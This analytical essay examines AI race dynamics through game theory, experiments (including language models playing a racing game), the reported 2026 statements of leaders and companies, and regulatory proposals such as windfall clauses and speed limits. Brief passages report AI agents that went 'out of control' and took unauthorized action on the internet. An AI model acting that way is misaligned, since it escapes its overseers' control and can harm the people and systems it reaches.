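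In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus found more mixed results. She used news coverage to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, then compared how their countries fared in international disputes. Countries whose leaders had this reputation were worse at deterring challenges. Once a crisis had begun, the reputation sometimes hurt and sometimes helped, depending on the circumstances. These are correlations, and leaders whom journalists call mad may also pick more fights.

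In an earlier article, *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus used case studies of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi to distinguish different kinds of apparent madness. She argued that a leader gains most by seeming to care extremely about one issue, because other governments can then hope to satisfy him by giving way on it. A leader who seems unbalanced about everything is also frightening, but other governments have less reason to make him concessions.

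Joshua Schwartz (2023) used survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* to examine how a leader's perceived madness affects foreign opponents and the public at home. He found limited advantages in bargaining abroad and a substantial loss of domestic support. That loss could weaken the strategy itself, since a foreign government may doubt that an unpopular leader can carry out his threats. Survey respondents face none of the dangers of a real crisis, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

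The problem of trust that Seitz and Talmadge describe can be put into the chicken game above. Let y be what the rival gets by giving way to a racer, which was 2 in the table. The rival gives way when

q > 1/(1 + y).

When y is 2, the threshold is 1/3, as before. But the more unhinged the government looks, the more its rival will dread living under its power, which lowers y. If y falls to 0.5, the rival gives way only when q is above 2/3. A fierce speech that raised q from 40% to 60% but lowered y from 2 to 0.5 would therefore make a rival race when it had been about to give way.

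This problem is probably worse for superintelligence than for the disputes in these studies. A government that concedes superintelligence to a reckless rival might never be able to defend itself again, whereas a government that withdraws troops from a border can send them back if the other side breaks its word.

### Trump's refusal to put on the brakes

President Trump's comments in September 2026 look at first like the move of a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve. On 26 September, the day after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country led China by at least a year, perhaps by a year and a half or two, and that he was "not looking to open it up".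 Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reported that three days later he promised never to stifle AI and said the race would have no "second place".

A threat in the game of chicken is meant to make the other side do something, and Trump didn't ask China to do anything. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If he believed that, he saw no dispute for China to back down from. The two governments also agreed at the summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A leader who wanted to seem dangerously unpredictable would have little use for a channel that prevents misunderstandings.

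Trump also gave an ordinary reason for going ahead. Mint reports that when asked about working with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A player trying to look reckless would want others to think that he saw the danger and would carry on regardless. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump instead told Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, in a phone call to a conference on 14 September that the worries were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world.

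Domestic politics may explain part of what he said. His comments came two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown and less than two months before the midterm elections. He wrote on social media that a conspiracy against AI and data centres pleased only China (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*). He was arguing with American critics, and the post would be an odd message to send to Beijing. But his position wasn't an obvious way to win votes. In the Politico poll, slightly more people on the right wanted a pause than wanted development to continue, and midterm voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026).

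The simplest reading is that he meant it. He gave the same reason to different audiences for weeks, and it fits the high value he places on winning. Outsiders can't rule out that he also hoped to discourage China, but a speech is easy to make and to take back, so it would have been a weak commitment even if he had intended one.

In a game of chicken, a rival might not care whether the other driver is bluffing, stubborn or unworried. A driver who doesn't believe that crashes hurt is as hard to scare as one with no steering wheel, and *Racing to Ruin* would classify him as a crazy type even if he were calm. Unlike a committed racer, though, he might stop if a rival could show him the danger.

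### Developers who will stop if their rivals do

AI companies usually make their plans depend on what others do, and seldom say that they will race regardless. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's reply that he would prefer that too. Amodei added that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement under which both sides slow down. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

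Statements like these describe the preferences of an assurance game. A believable promise to do whatever the rival does can work much better than looking reckless. The rival then chooses between both sides holding back and both racing, which are worth 3 and 2.5 to it in the assurance game, and 3 and 0 in chicken. The rival does better by holding back in either game, so a government or company that makes this promise doesn't need to know which game it is in. It gives up the chance of getting 4 in chicken but avoids most of the danger of getting 0.

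For this to work, the promise must be both to continue if rivals continue and to stop if they stop. A rival who hears only the first half has no reason to stop, because the other side might continue anyway. Rivals must also be able to meet the condition. If a company will pause only when every developer in every country has paused, a single holdout releases it from its promise. Amodei told CBS News in September that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Altman wrote that month, in a post that Reporter.gr quotes, that competition within America could not justify recklessness, but he didn't say whether competition with China could.

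David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thought the companies were using their rivals as an excuse not to slow down. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that if their unreleased models scared them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and noted that they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

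A company can use a conditional vow to tell rivals that it would return their restraint and, at the same time, to tell a government that only a rule for everyone will work. The vow can also be an excuse for a company that has no wish to stop. A company's unilateral actions are better evidence of its preferences. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model", Mint reported. OpenAI was therefore willing to give up something without waiting for every rival, although holding back one model is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race.

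### Did any rival give way?

None of the reports from the following two months shows China slowing its AI development because Trump refused to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build up its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China would have less need for its own chip industry if it had decided to slow down. But American export controls gave it a separate reason to build one, so it might have done so even if Trump had called for a pause.

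China did respond to those controls. The United States tightened them again on 16 November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, while Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug and promised more cooperation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero saw the warmth as an attempt to stop further controls. China could court Trump and still race as fast as its available chips allow.

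Some Chinese commentators didn't think that American talk about speed revealed much. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed interviews from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in which experts treated both calls to slow down and refusals to slow down as ways of containing China. One, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said that no company would actually slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Neither outlet is neutral, and these experts don't speak for Xi. But their reaction resembles the failure that Seitz and Talmadge describe, in which the target hears something other than what the sender meant. The same listeners would also take a sincere offer of restraint for a trick.

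The clearest shift among the companies followed a call for restraint. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's proposal within days, and Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, indicated that he agreed. Their support doesn't prove that an offer works better than a threat, because the companies had also just been through a series of incidents in which AI agents went out of control. Agreeing in public is also easy. Still, no leading developer appears to have dropped out because a competitor seemed too reckless to beat.

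The clearest change of position in either government was Trump's. On 20 November, less than two months after ruling out brakes on AI, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". WGCU found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, and said competition for the lead would continue.

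This is hard to present as a concession to a Chinese threat. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. The guardrails also came after a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. He may have begun to take the danger more seriously. If so, a rival who had treated him in September as unable to change course would have been wrong.

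## Does risk tolerance explain who races?

In an experiment with paid volunteers, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people's attitude to ordinary gambles didn't predict how recklessly they raced. It should have if the people who race are simply the ones who like to gamble.

### A race between two strangers

They recruited people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each person first took a standard test of risk preference devised by the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman. The test asks people to pick one of six coin tosses. The safest paid 28 tokens whichever way the coin fell, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70. A hundred tokens were worth £2.

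The computer then matched people in pairs, and each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more straight away. They then saw each other's choices. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, or each player won 50 if they tied.

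A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had chosen it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. Players who lost the race couldn't suffer a setback.

The next table, calculated from the experiment's payoffs, shows how many tokens a player could expect to earn if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

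| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two options should do what the rival does, as in an assurance game.

But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, and a little recklessness was very profitable. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to win by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, it carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 tokens. The temptation is similar to the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team gains by being slightly less careful than its rival.

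### What predicted unsafe choices

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that risk preferences would affect how often people chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and those who had picked the riskier coin tosses were no more likely to choose it.

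A follow-up by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), *Humans Are More Diverse*, rechecked the second result and found a correlation of −0.015 between risk preference and unsafe choices. Based on 341 people, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.12 and 0.09. Risk preference, as measured by the coin tosses, would therefore explain less than 2% of the differences in players' unsafe choices. One choice among six coin tosses is a rough measure, though, and a better one might have shown a stronger link. Pham and colleagues also found that people with different risk preferences tended to follow different patterns of play but took about as many unsafe steps overall.

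The amount of danger made a small difference. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing the first results, and its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time. That was only about 8 percentage points higher than in the group with a maximum risk of 90%.

The rival's previous choice predicted unsafe choices better than risk tolerance did. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. At those odds, someone who would otherwise choose it 45% of the time would choose it 65% of the time. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis registered in advance, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

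The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Position also depends partly on earlier choices, since players get ahead by choosing unsafe development.

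Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their registered predictions failed, and they call this part of the work exploratory. They also warn that the link with the rival's last move may not be causal, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

### Safe losers and a £2 prize

In this game, a setback took away only the winner's earnings, so a very cautious player could avoid all risk by losing. But a lab that drops out of a real race is still exposed to its rival's AI, so disliking risk may not favor either racing or dropping out.

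The prize was worth £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. They were volunteers, 44% of them South African, and there is no particular reason to think they resemble the heads of AI companies. They also knew the exact odds, whereas nobody knows the odds of losing control of a superintelligence.

The experiment's most serious limitation in explaining who races is that everyone competed for the same prize of 100 tokens. Some players may have badly wanted to beat a stranger, but the experiment didn't measure this, and none of them had to imagine living under a rival's rule. The results suggest that risk tolerance explains little about who races when the prize is the same for everybody. They don't show how much can be explained by differences in what people think winning is worth.

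### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the original experiment, had AI language models play the same two-player game. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. The table leaves out one Gemini model, whose results fell between those of the other two.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
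| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Each model's play was less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its choices changed much more with the risk than people's did.

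GPT-5.4-nano took risks nearly as often as people did on average, but its choices followed a different pattern. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Assigning the models a risk attitude had a very large effect on their choices. The researchers described the executive each model was playing on a six-step scale from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players grouped by their measured risk preference differed far less, with group averages between 49% and 62%. But the people brought their own attitudes to the game, while the models were following an instruction, so this doesn't show that the models have stable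 risk preferences.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues report this test only for Qwen, so the seven models in the comparison may have understood the game better, but several of those are also small, cheap models. Pham and colleagues call all their findings exploratory.

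### One choice, three possible reasons

Real developers' choices are even harder to interpret than those of players in an experiment, because an observer doesn't know the developers' payoffs. Suppose a rival lab will go ahead regardless of what others do. Three other labs each say that the race will carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if they join. Each would have an even chance of winning and values winning safely at 100.

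| Lab | Worth of the rival's safe success | Risk if the lab stays out | Worth of staying out | Worth of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8% | 92 | 90 | Stays out |
| 2 | 60 | 8% | 55.2 | 72 | Races |
| 3 | 100 | 12% | 88 | 90 | Races |

Labs 1 and 2 have the same beliefs, but lab 2 wants to win and lab 1 doesn't care who wins. Labs 1 and 3 have the same values, but lab 3 thinks its own presence makes the race safer. If asked, the head of each lab would put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Neither lab 2 nor lab 3 is unusually tolerant of risk, but an observer who heard those answers and saw both labs race might conclude that they were.

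Two executives can also give the same answer but believe different things. One may have worked out an estimate of 10%, while the other may, as Axios noted, be using "10%" only as shorthand for deep uncertainty.

### When wanting to win changes the estimate

Values and beliefs are also hard to separate because values can shape beliefs. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, a person who wants a conclusion to be true looks harder for evidence for it and is quicker to find fault with evidence against it.

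In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues showed that knowing which side they were on changed how people judged the same evidence, even when they were paid to judge it accurately. They gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. They also paid people for accurately guessing what a judge would award. When people learned their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of negotiations failed. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% failed.

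Someone who joins an AI lab and then reads about the dangers of AI already has a stake in how large the risk is. He might come to think it is small because he wants to keep working on the technology. His stated estimate would then partly reflect his values, and his decision to race would look like an honest disagreement about the facts.

People at AI companies who give high estimates, such as Hubinger and several chief executives, don't fit this pattern well. But motivated reasoning could still affect what they believe about their own companies, since a person who can't deny the danger may find it easier to believe that his company makes things better. People tend to flatter themselves in this way. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), Ola Svenson reported that 88% of a group of American students thought they drove more safely than the group's median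 driver. Beliefs about a lab's good influence are harder to check than beliefs about driving, because nobody can see how the race would have gone without the lab.

### Do estimates depend on who pays the salary?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, 5%. If working for an AI company made people play down the danger, the industry estimate should be lower. The two groups also gave the same median probabilities that AI that outperforms humans would be bad or extremely bad overall. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, giving a median probability of 30% to a future that is good on balance, compared with 25% in academia.

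Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a similar result from a different question. When a survey asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, about 3% mentioned existential risk, and the share was about the same in universities and companies. The question measures what comes to mind first, though, so a researcher who names misinformation may still think extinction is fairly likely.

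These results count against a large effect of working in industry, but they can't rule one out at the leading labs, because "industry" covers every firm that employs AI researchers and few of those firms are trying to build superintelligence. People also choose their employers, so estimates of the danger will be low at leading labs if optimists join and worried people leave, even if the job changes nobody's mind. Some labs may instead attract people who want to work on safety, and estimates there could be high even if the job makes everyone a little more complacent.

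Familiarity with the subject made more difference than the type of employer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median estimate was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about extinction and 5% among those who had thought little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. Either way, some of those who race without much worry may do so because they haven't looked into the danger, rather than out of boldness or self-deception.

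### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what a racing lab would do if its circumstances changed. The next table describes four labs, each of which races for a single reason and is otherwise fairly cautious.

| What happens | Thinks the danger is small | Tolerates a large danger | Wants to beat its rival | Thinks it makes the race safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
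| The rival stops for good, and everyone can verify it | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Strong evidence appears that the danger is large | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The rival proves to be much the safer of the two | Continues | Continues | Continues | Drops out |

A lab whose leaders have talked themselves into a low estimate would probably continue in all three cases, because they would explain the new evidence away. They would act like the leaders of a lab that tolerates a large danger, while still saying the danger was small. To distinguish them from honest skeptics, someone would have to ask them beforehand what evidence would change their minds, then see whether it did.

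The clearest evidence about values would come from actors who publicly accept the same estimate of the danger, agree about how much their own actions affect it, and still choose differently while their rivals' behavior stays the same. Rivals' behavior seldom stays the same long enough to make that comparison. Coxon and Hubinger faced the same competitors, but they were choosing where to work, not whether to race.

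Researchers can also ask people separately how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported a survey that asked American national security specialists both questions. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. The estimates of 61% were at or above the highest probability they would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI.

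Many of these specialists belong to the institutions that would run a national race, and most thought the danger had already reached the limit of what they would accept. If their views are typical, an unusual appetite for risk among security officials doesn't explain why the United States is racing. But they may not be typical. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, and 111 of the 350 people they invited completed the survey, according to its full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The Future of Life Institute supported the work. The limits people gave must also depend on how much they value American leadership and what they expect China to do, so even this survey doesn't isolate their attitude to risk.

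Private conduct sometimes reveals beliefs that public statements don't. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied how bankers who packaged mortgages into securities bought and sold their own homes, to test whether they had known that house prices were about to collapse. Someone who expected a crash should have sold or put off buying. On average the bankers did neither, which suggests that they didn't expect one. The method would be harder to use with AI executives, because nobody can profit from having predicted extinction. Their choices would also be harder to interpret, since an executive who stopped saving for retirement might expect either to die or to live in a world so rich that savings don't matter.

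A modified version of Fernández Domingos and Han's game could separate the explanations more directly, at least for small stakes. Researchers could make a setback wipe out both players' earnings and give some players a larger prize for winning. They could pay players to estimate the risk accurately, before and after telling them the size of their prize. If players lowered their estimates after learning that their prize was large, wanting to win would have changed what they believed. To hold the rival's conduct fixed, researchers could replace the rival with a computer whose moves are announced in advance. Players who gave the same estimate and faced the same moves but still chose differently would have to differ in something other than their beliefs about the danger or the rival.

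## Can actors who value winning differently agree to slow down?

Actors A, B and C already shared an estimate of 10% and still chose differently, so more evidence about the danger may not lead them to the same choice. Better information helps if they are wrong about each other, for example about whether a rival would stop. But actors can agree to slow down without wanting the same things, as long as each prefers the agreement to what would happen without it. Negotiators can change what the outcomes are worth to each party, or offer each something it cares about more than the others do. A government can also require everyone to slow down, including those who would have refused.

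### Shares in a rival's success

Rivals can make losing less painful by owning part of each other. In the earlier example of a lab that joined a race against a committed racer, the lab valued its own success at 100 and the rival's at 70, so joining was worth 74.8 and staying out only 63. If the two companies have the same values and exchange enough shares to make either one's success worth 85 to both, joining is still worth 74.8, but staying out is now worth 0.90 × 85, or 76.5, so the lab stays out. The rival gains too, because racing alone is also worth 76.5 to it.

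This works only if the 30-point gap is mostly about money. If profit accounts for 10 of the 30 points, splitting all the profits equally raises the value of staying out to 67.5, and the lab still joins. Owning shares in a rival doesn't help a general who fears the other side's weapons or a founder who can't bear to come second. The stake must also be large and mutual. Google has owned part of Anthropic since 2023, but the two still compete.

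### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give a large part of any enormous future profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. In their version, the winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize. The "donation enmity", d, measures how bad a firm considers the donations compared with a disaster, and ranges from 0, where the firm values the donations as much as its own profits, to 1, where they are worth nothing to it.

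A firm values the donated part equally whoever wins, so it races only for the part that the winner keeps. The gap between winning and losing therefore shrinks from e, the firm's enmity, to (1 − τ)e. Winning itself is now worth 1 − τd instead of 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the enmity that determines how the firm behaves:

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The next table applies this to the earlier race in which the leader was ahead by 0.1 and the runner-up had an enmity of 0.8. Both firms have the same donation enmity.

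| Share pledged (τ) | Donation enmity (d) | Runner-up's effective enmity | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.73 | 13.8% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.42 | 23.8% | 0.05 |

If the firms like the causes that would receive the donations, the leader does much better by promising 90% of the prize than by promising nothing, because it is much more likely to survive to collect the rest. If the firms consider the donations almost as bad as a disaster, the leader would refuse to pledge anything.

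Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the earlier example, two teams with an enmity of 1 and full information each had an expected payoff of one sixth. If they pledge everything before they know who is ahead, neither has a reason to cut safety, and each gets 1 − d. They should both sign unless d is above five sixths.

The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm has to fear that it alone will give its profits away, but any one firm can block the clause by refusing to sign. A winner might also break its promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues find that a firm that learns it is leading usually still prefers the clause to no clause, but this finding applies only to firms that have not yet won.

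The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and give it away, which isn't true of glory. Suppose profit accounts for 0.2 of the runner-up's enmity of 0.8, and the other 0.6 comes from hating to lose. Even if the winner gave all its profits to causes that both firms valued fully, the enmity would fall only to 0.6, and the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 12.5% to about 17%. A committed successionist may not care who builds the successor, and would then have no enmity to reduce. The clause also doesn't change how much he values a world without humans.

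### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to count other people's losses. In principle, a regulator who could charge a developer according to how its technology turned out could make the developer want exactly what the public wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, explain that this falls short in practice because the regulator may learn about the harm only in the distant future, and because limited liability means a company can't lose more than it has. Their example is the financial industry, where limited liability encouraged excessive risk-taking before the 2008 crisis.

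A disaster that killed 10 million people, the size used in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, would cost $100 trillion at the $10 million per life that Jones assumed. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so lawsuits that took the company's entire value would cover about 1.5% of the damage, and no one would be alive to sue after human extinction.

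Compulsory insurance would turn part of a possible future penalty into a bill the company pays now. That could influence an executive who denies the danger, because the company would owe the premium whatever he believed. But no insurer could pay $100 trillion either, so insurance suits smaller accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. It could still reduce the larger danger if the same precautions prevent both.

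Someone who wants to be first may accept the insurance premium as a cost of competing, though a high enough premium could leave them unable to afford it. Neither liability nor insurance gives a committed successionist, who wants AI to replace humanity, a reason to avoid extinction itself.

### Paying for delay

Patients who want AI to cure them are worse off when development slows down. Actor B, who valued holding back at 80 and accepted a risk of up to 20%, could be one of them. If governments funded other medical research during the delay, and this raised the value B places on holding back to 92, B would accept a risk of at most 8% and would no longer go ahead at 10%. Money alone would raise that value less for a patient who expects to die during the pause.

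The public could also pay companies to wait. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk of death, removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. That is more than twice the value of Anthropic, and a year's delay would cost the company's owners far less than its whole value. So both sides could gain from a deal. But paying people to stop dangerous projects rewards anyone who starts one. Each lab could also hold out for most of the money by threatening to race alone.

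A deal with a successionist would have to offer something he wants. Suppose he values an AI-only world at 80, holding back at 80 and safe success at 100. He would then accept any risk. If humanity credibly promised to create conscious, flourishing AI later and give it a large share of the available resources, waiting might be worth 95 to him. The highest risk he would accept would then be (100 − 95)/(100 − 80), or 25%. People who care mainly about the next century might give up little they value by making such a promise. But he would have to trust their descendants to keep it, and a successionist who objects to humans being in charge at all would still refuse.

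Two actors who each want to be first are harder to satisfy. A treaty could guarantee the current leader the right to launch first after a pause, but then the runner-up would have no reason to sign.

### A limit that binds everyone

A regulator that can stop every developer doesn't have to satisfy them all, but it must choose a limit without knowing what each one wants or has privately discovered. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, a regulator faces a single developer whose technology may be beneficial or harmful. The developer learns more as it builds, can't undo what it has built, and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does on the same evidence. This may be because it is less averse to risk, ignores harm to others, or receives an outsized share of the gains.

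The policy that gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome is a fixed fee and a firm cap on how far development may go. The fee takes all the gain that the developer expects on present evidence, so the regulator sets the cap where the two sides' combined payoff is highest. Suppose that, on present evidence, the regulator would prefer to stop at size 10 and the developer at size 30. The cap then falls between them, say at 18. If the developer discovers at size 6 that the technology is very dangerous, it stops by itself, which the more cautious regulator also wants. If it finds only mildly worrying evidence, it may continue until it reaches the cap. A charge for each step below the cap could make the developer stop when both sides would gain from continuing.

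Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, without a cap, a developer that sees no disaster could grow more confident and keep building, even though the remaining danger becomes more serious as the technology advances. In one of their examples, the developer dislikes risk too, but the possible loss still has no limit if the regulator is more than twice as risk-averse.

A fee and a cap remain the best policy even when the regulator knows only a range of possible attitudes to risk that the developer might have, although the range affects where the cap should be. The same kind of rule could therefore cover bold and cautious labs, but the model doesn't include competition between them, so it doesn't show how they would respond to each other.

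In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow people to learn by waiting as well as by building. The best worst-case policy is then an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have advanced by each date and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. With a finite number of technology levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator would always still want to follow later.

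That guarantee covers developers who agree with the regulator about which outcomes are better but give more weight to large gains or less weight to harm. It doesn't cover a committed successionist, who disagrees about which outcomes are better. If he discovered privately that his AI would wipe out humanity, he might keep going until he reached the limit. The limit would still restrain him, but the regulator would need its own evidence because it couldn't count on him to stop early. The same is true of someone who would accept danger to avoid losing.

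Outsiders must also be able to see how far each lab has gone. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that faster news of what a rival is doing can at first undermine a joint stop when the firms trust each other moderately. A regulator that can stop every firm depends less on that trust.

### What the companies did in 2026

Hassabis and Amodei said in January that they would favor a pause if everyone else paused, but they gave up nothing by saying so. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits a company that wants to slow down but not alone, and also one that had come to regret a burdensome promise.

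More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh write in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as a call to prepare to "potentially" slow frontier AI development. A signatory could still oppose slowing down now.

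On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development to let safety research and institutions catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model.

By November Zuckerberg was calling for all labs to spend most of their computing power on customers, a common rule of the kind Gan studies. But a bare majority would change little. If labs spent 50% on customers and 5% on safety, they could still spend 45% on making AI more capable. By Gan's formula, this split would lengthen the 18-month takeoff by less than three weeks. Even halving capability research from 50% to 25% would add only about four months, because computing power keeps growing.

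On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Audits could make labs more careful, but each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Executives could therefore sign it easily whether they would do almost anything to win or wanted to stop.

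The companies' pauses are better evidence because the companies gave something up by pausing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that both companies had temporarily halted some training after their AI agents took unauthorized action on the internet. But a company may pause after such an accident simply to protect itself.

On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, which had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the delay was at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than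 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

This sacrifice was real but probably small. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two equal rivals reduces a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%, which lowers its expected value by about 4%. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, UA.News reported, although a broker had just recommended them and they had joined a major stock index.

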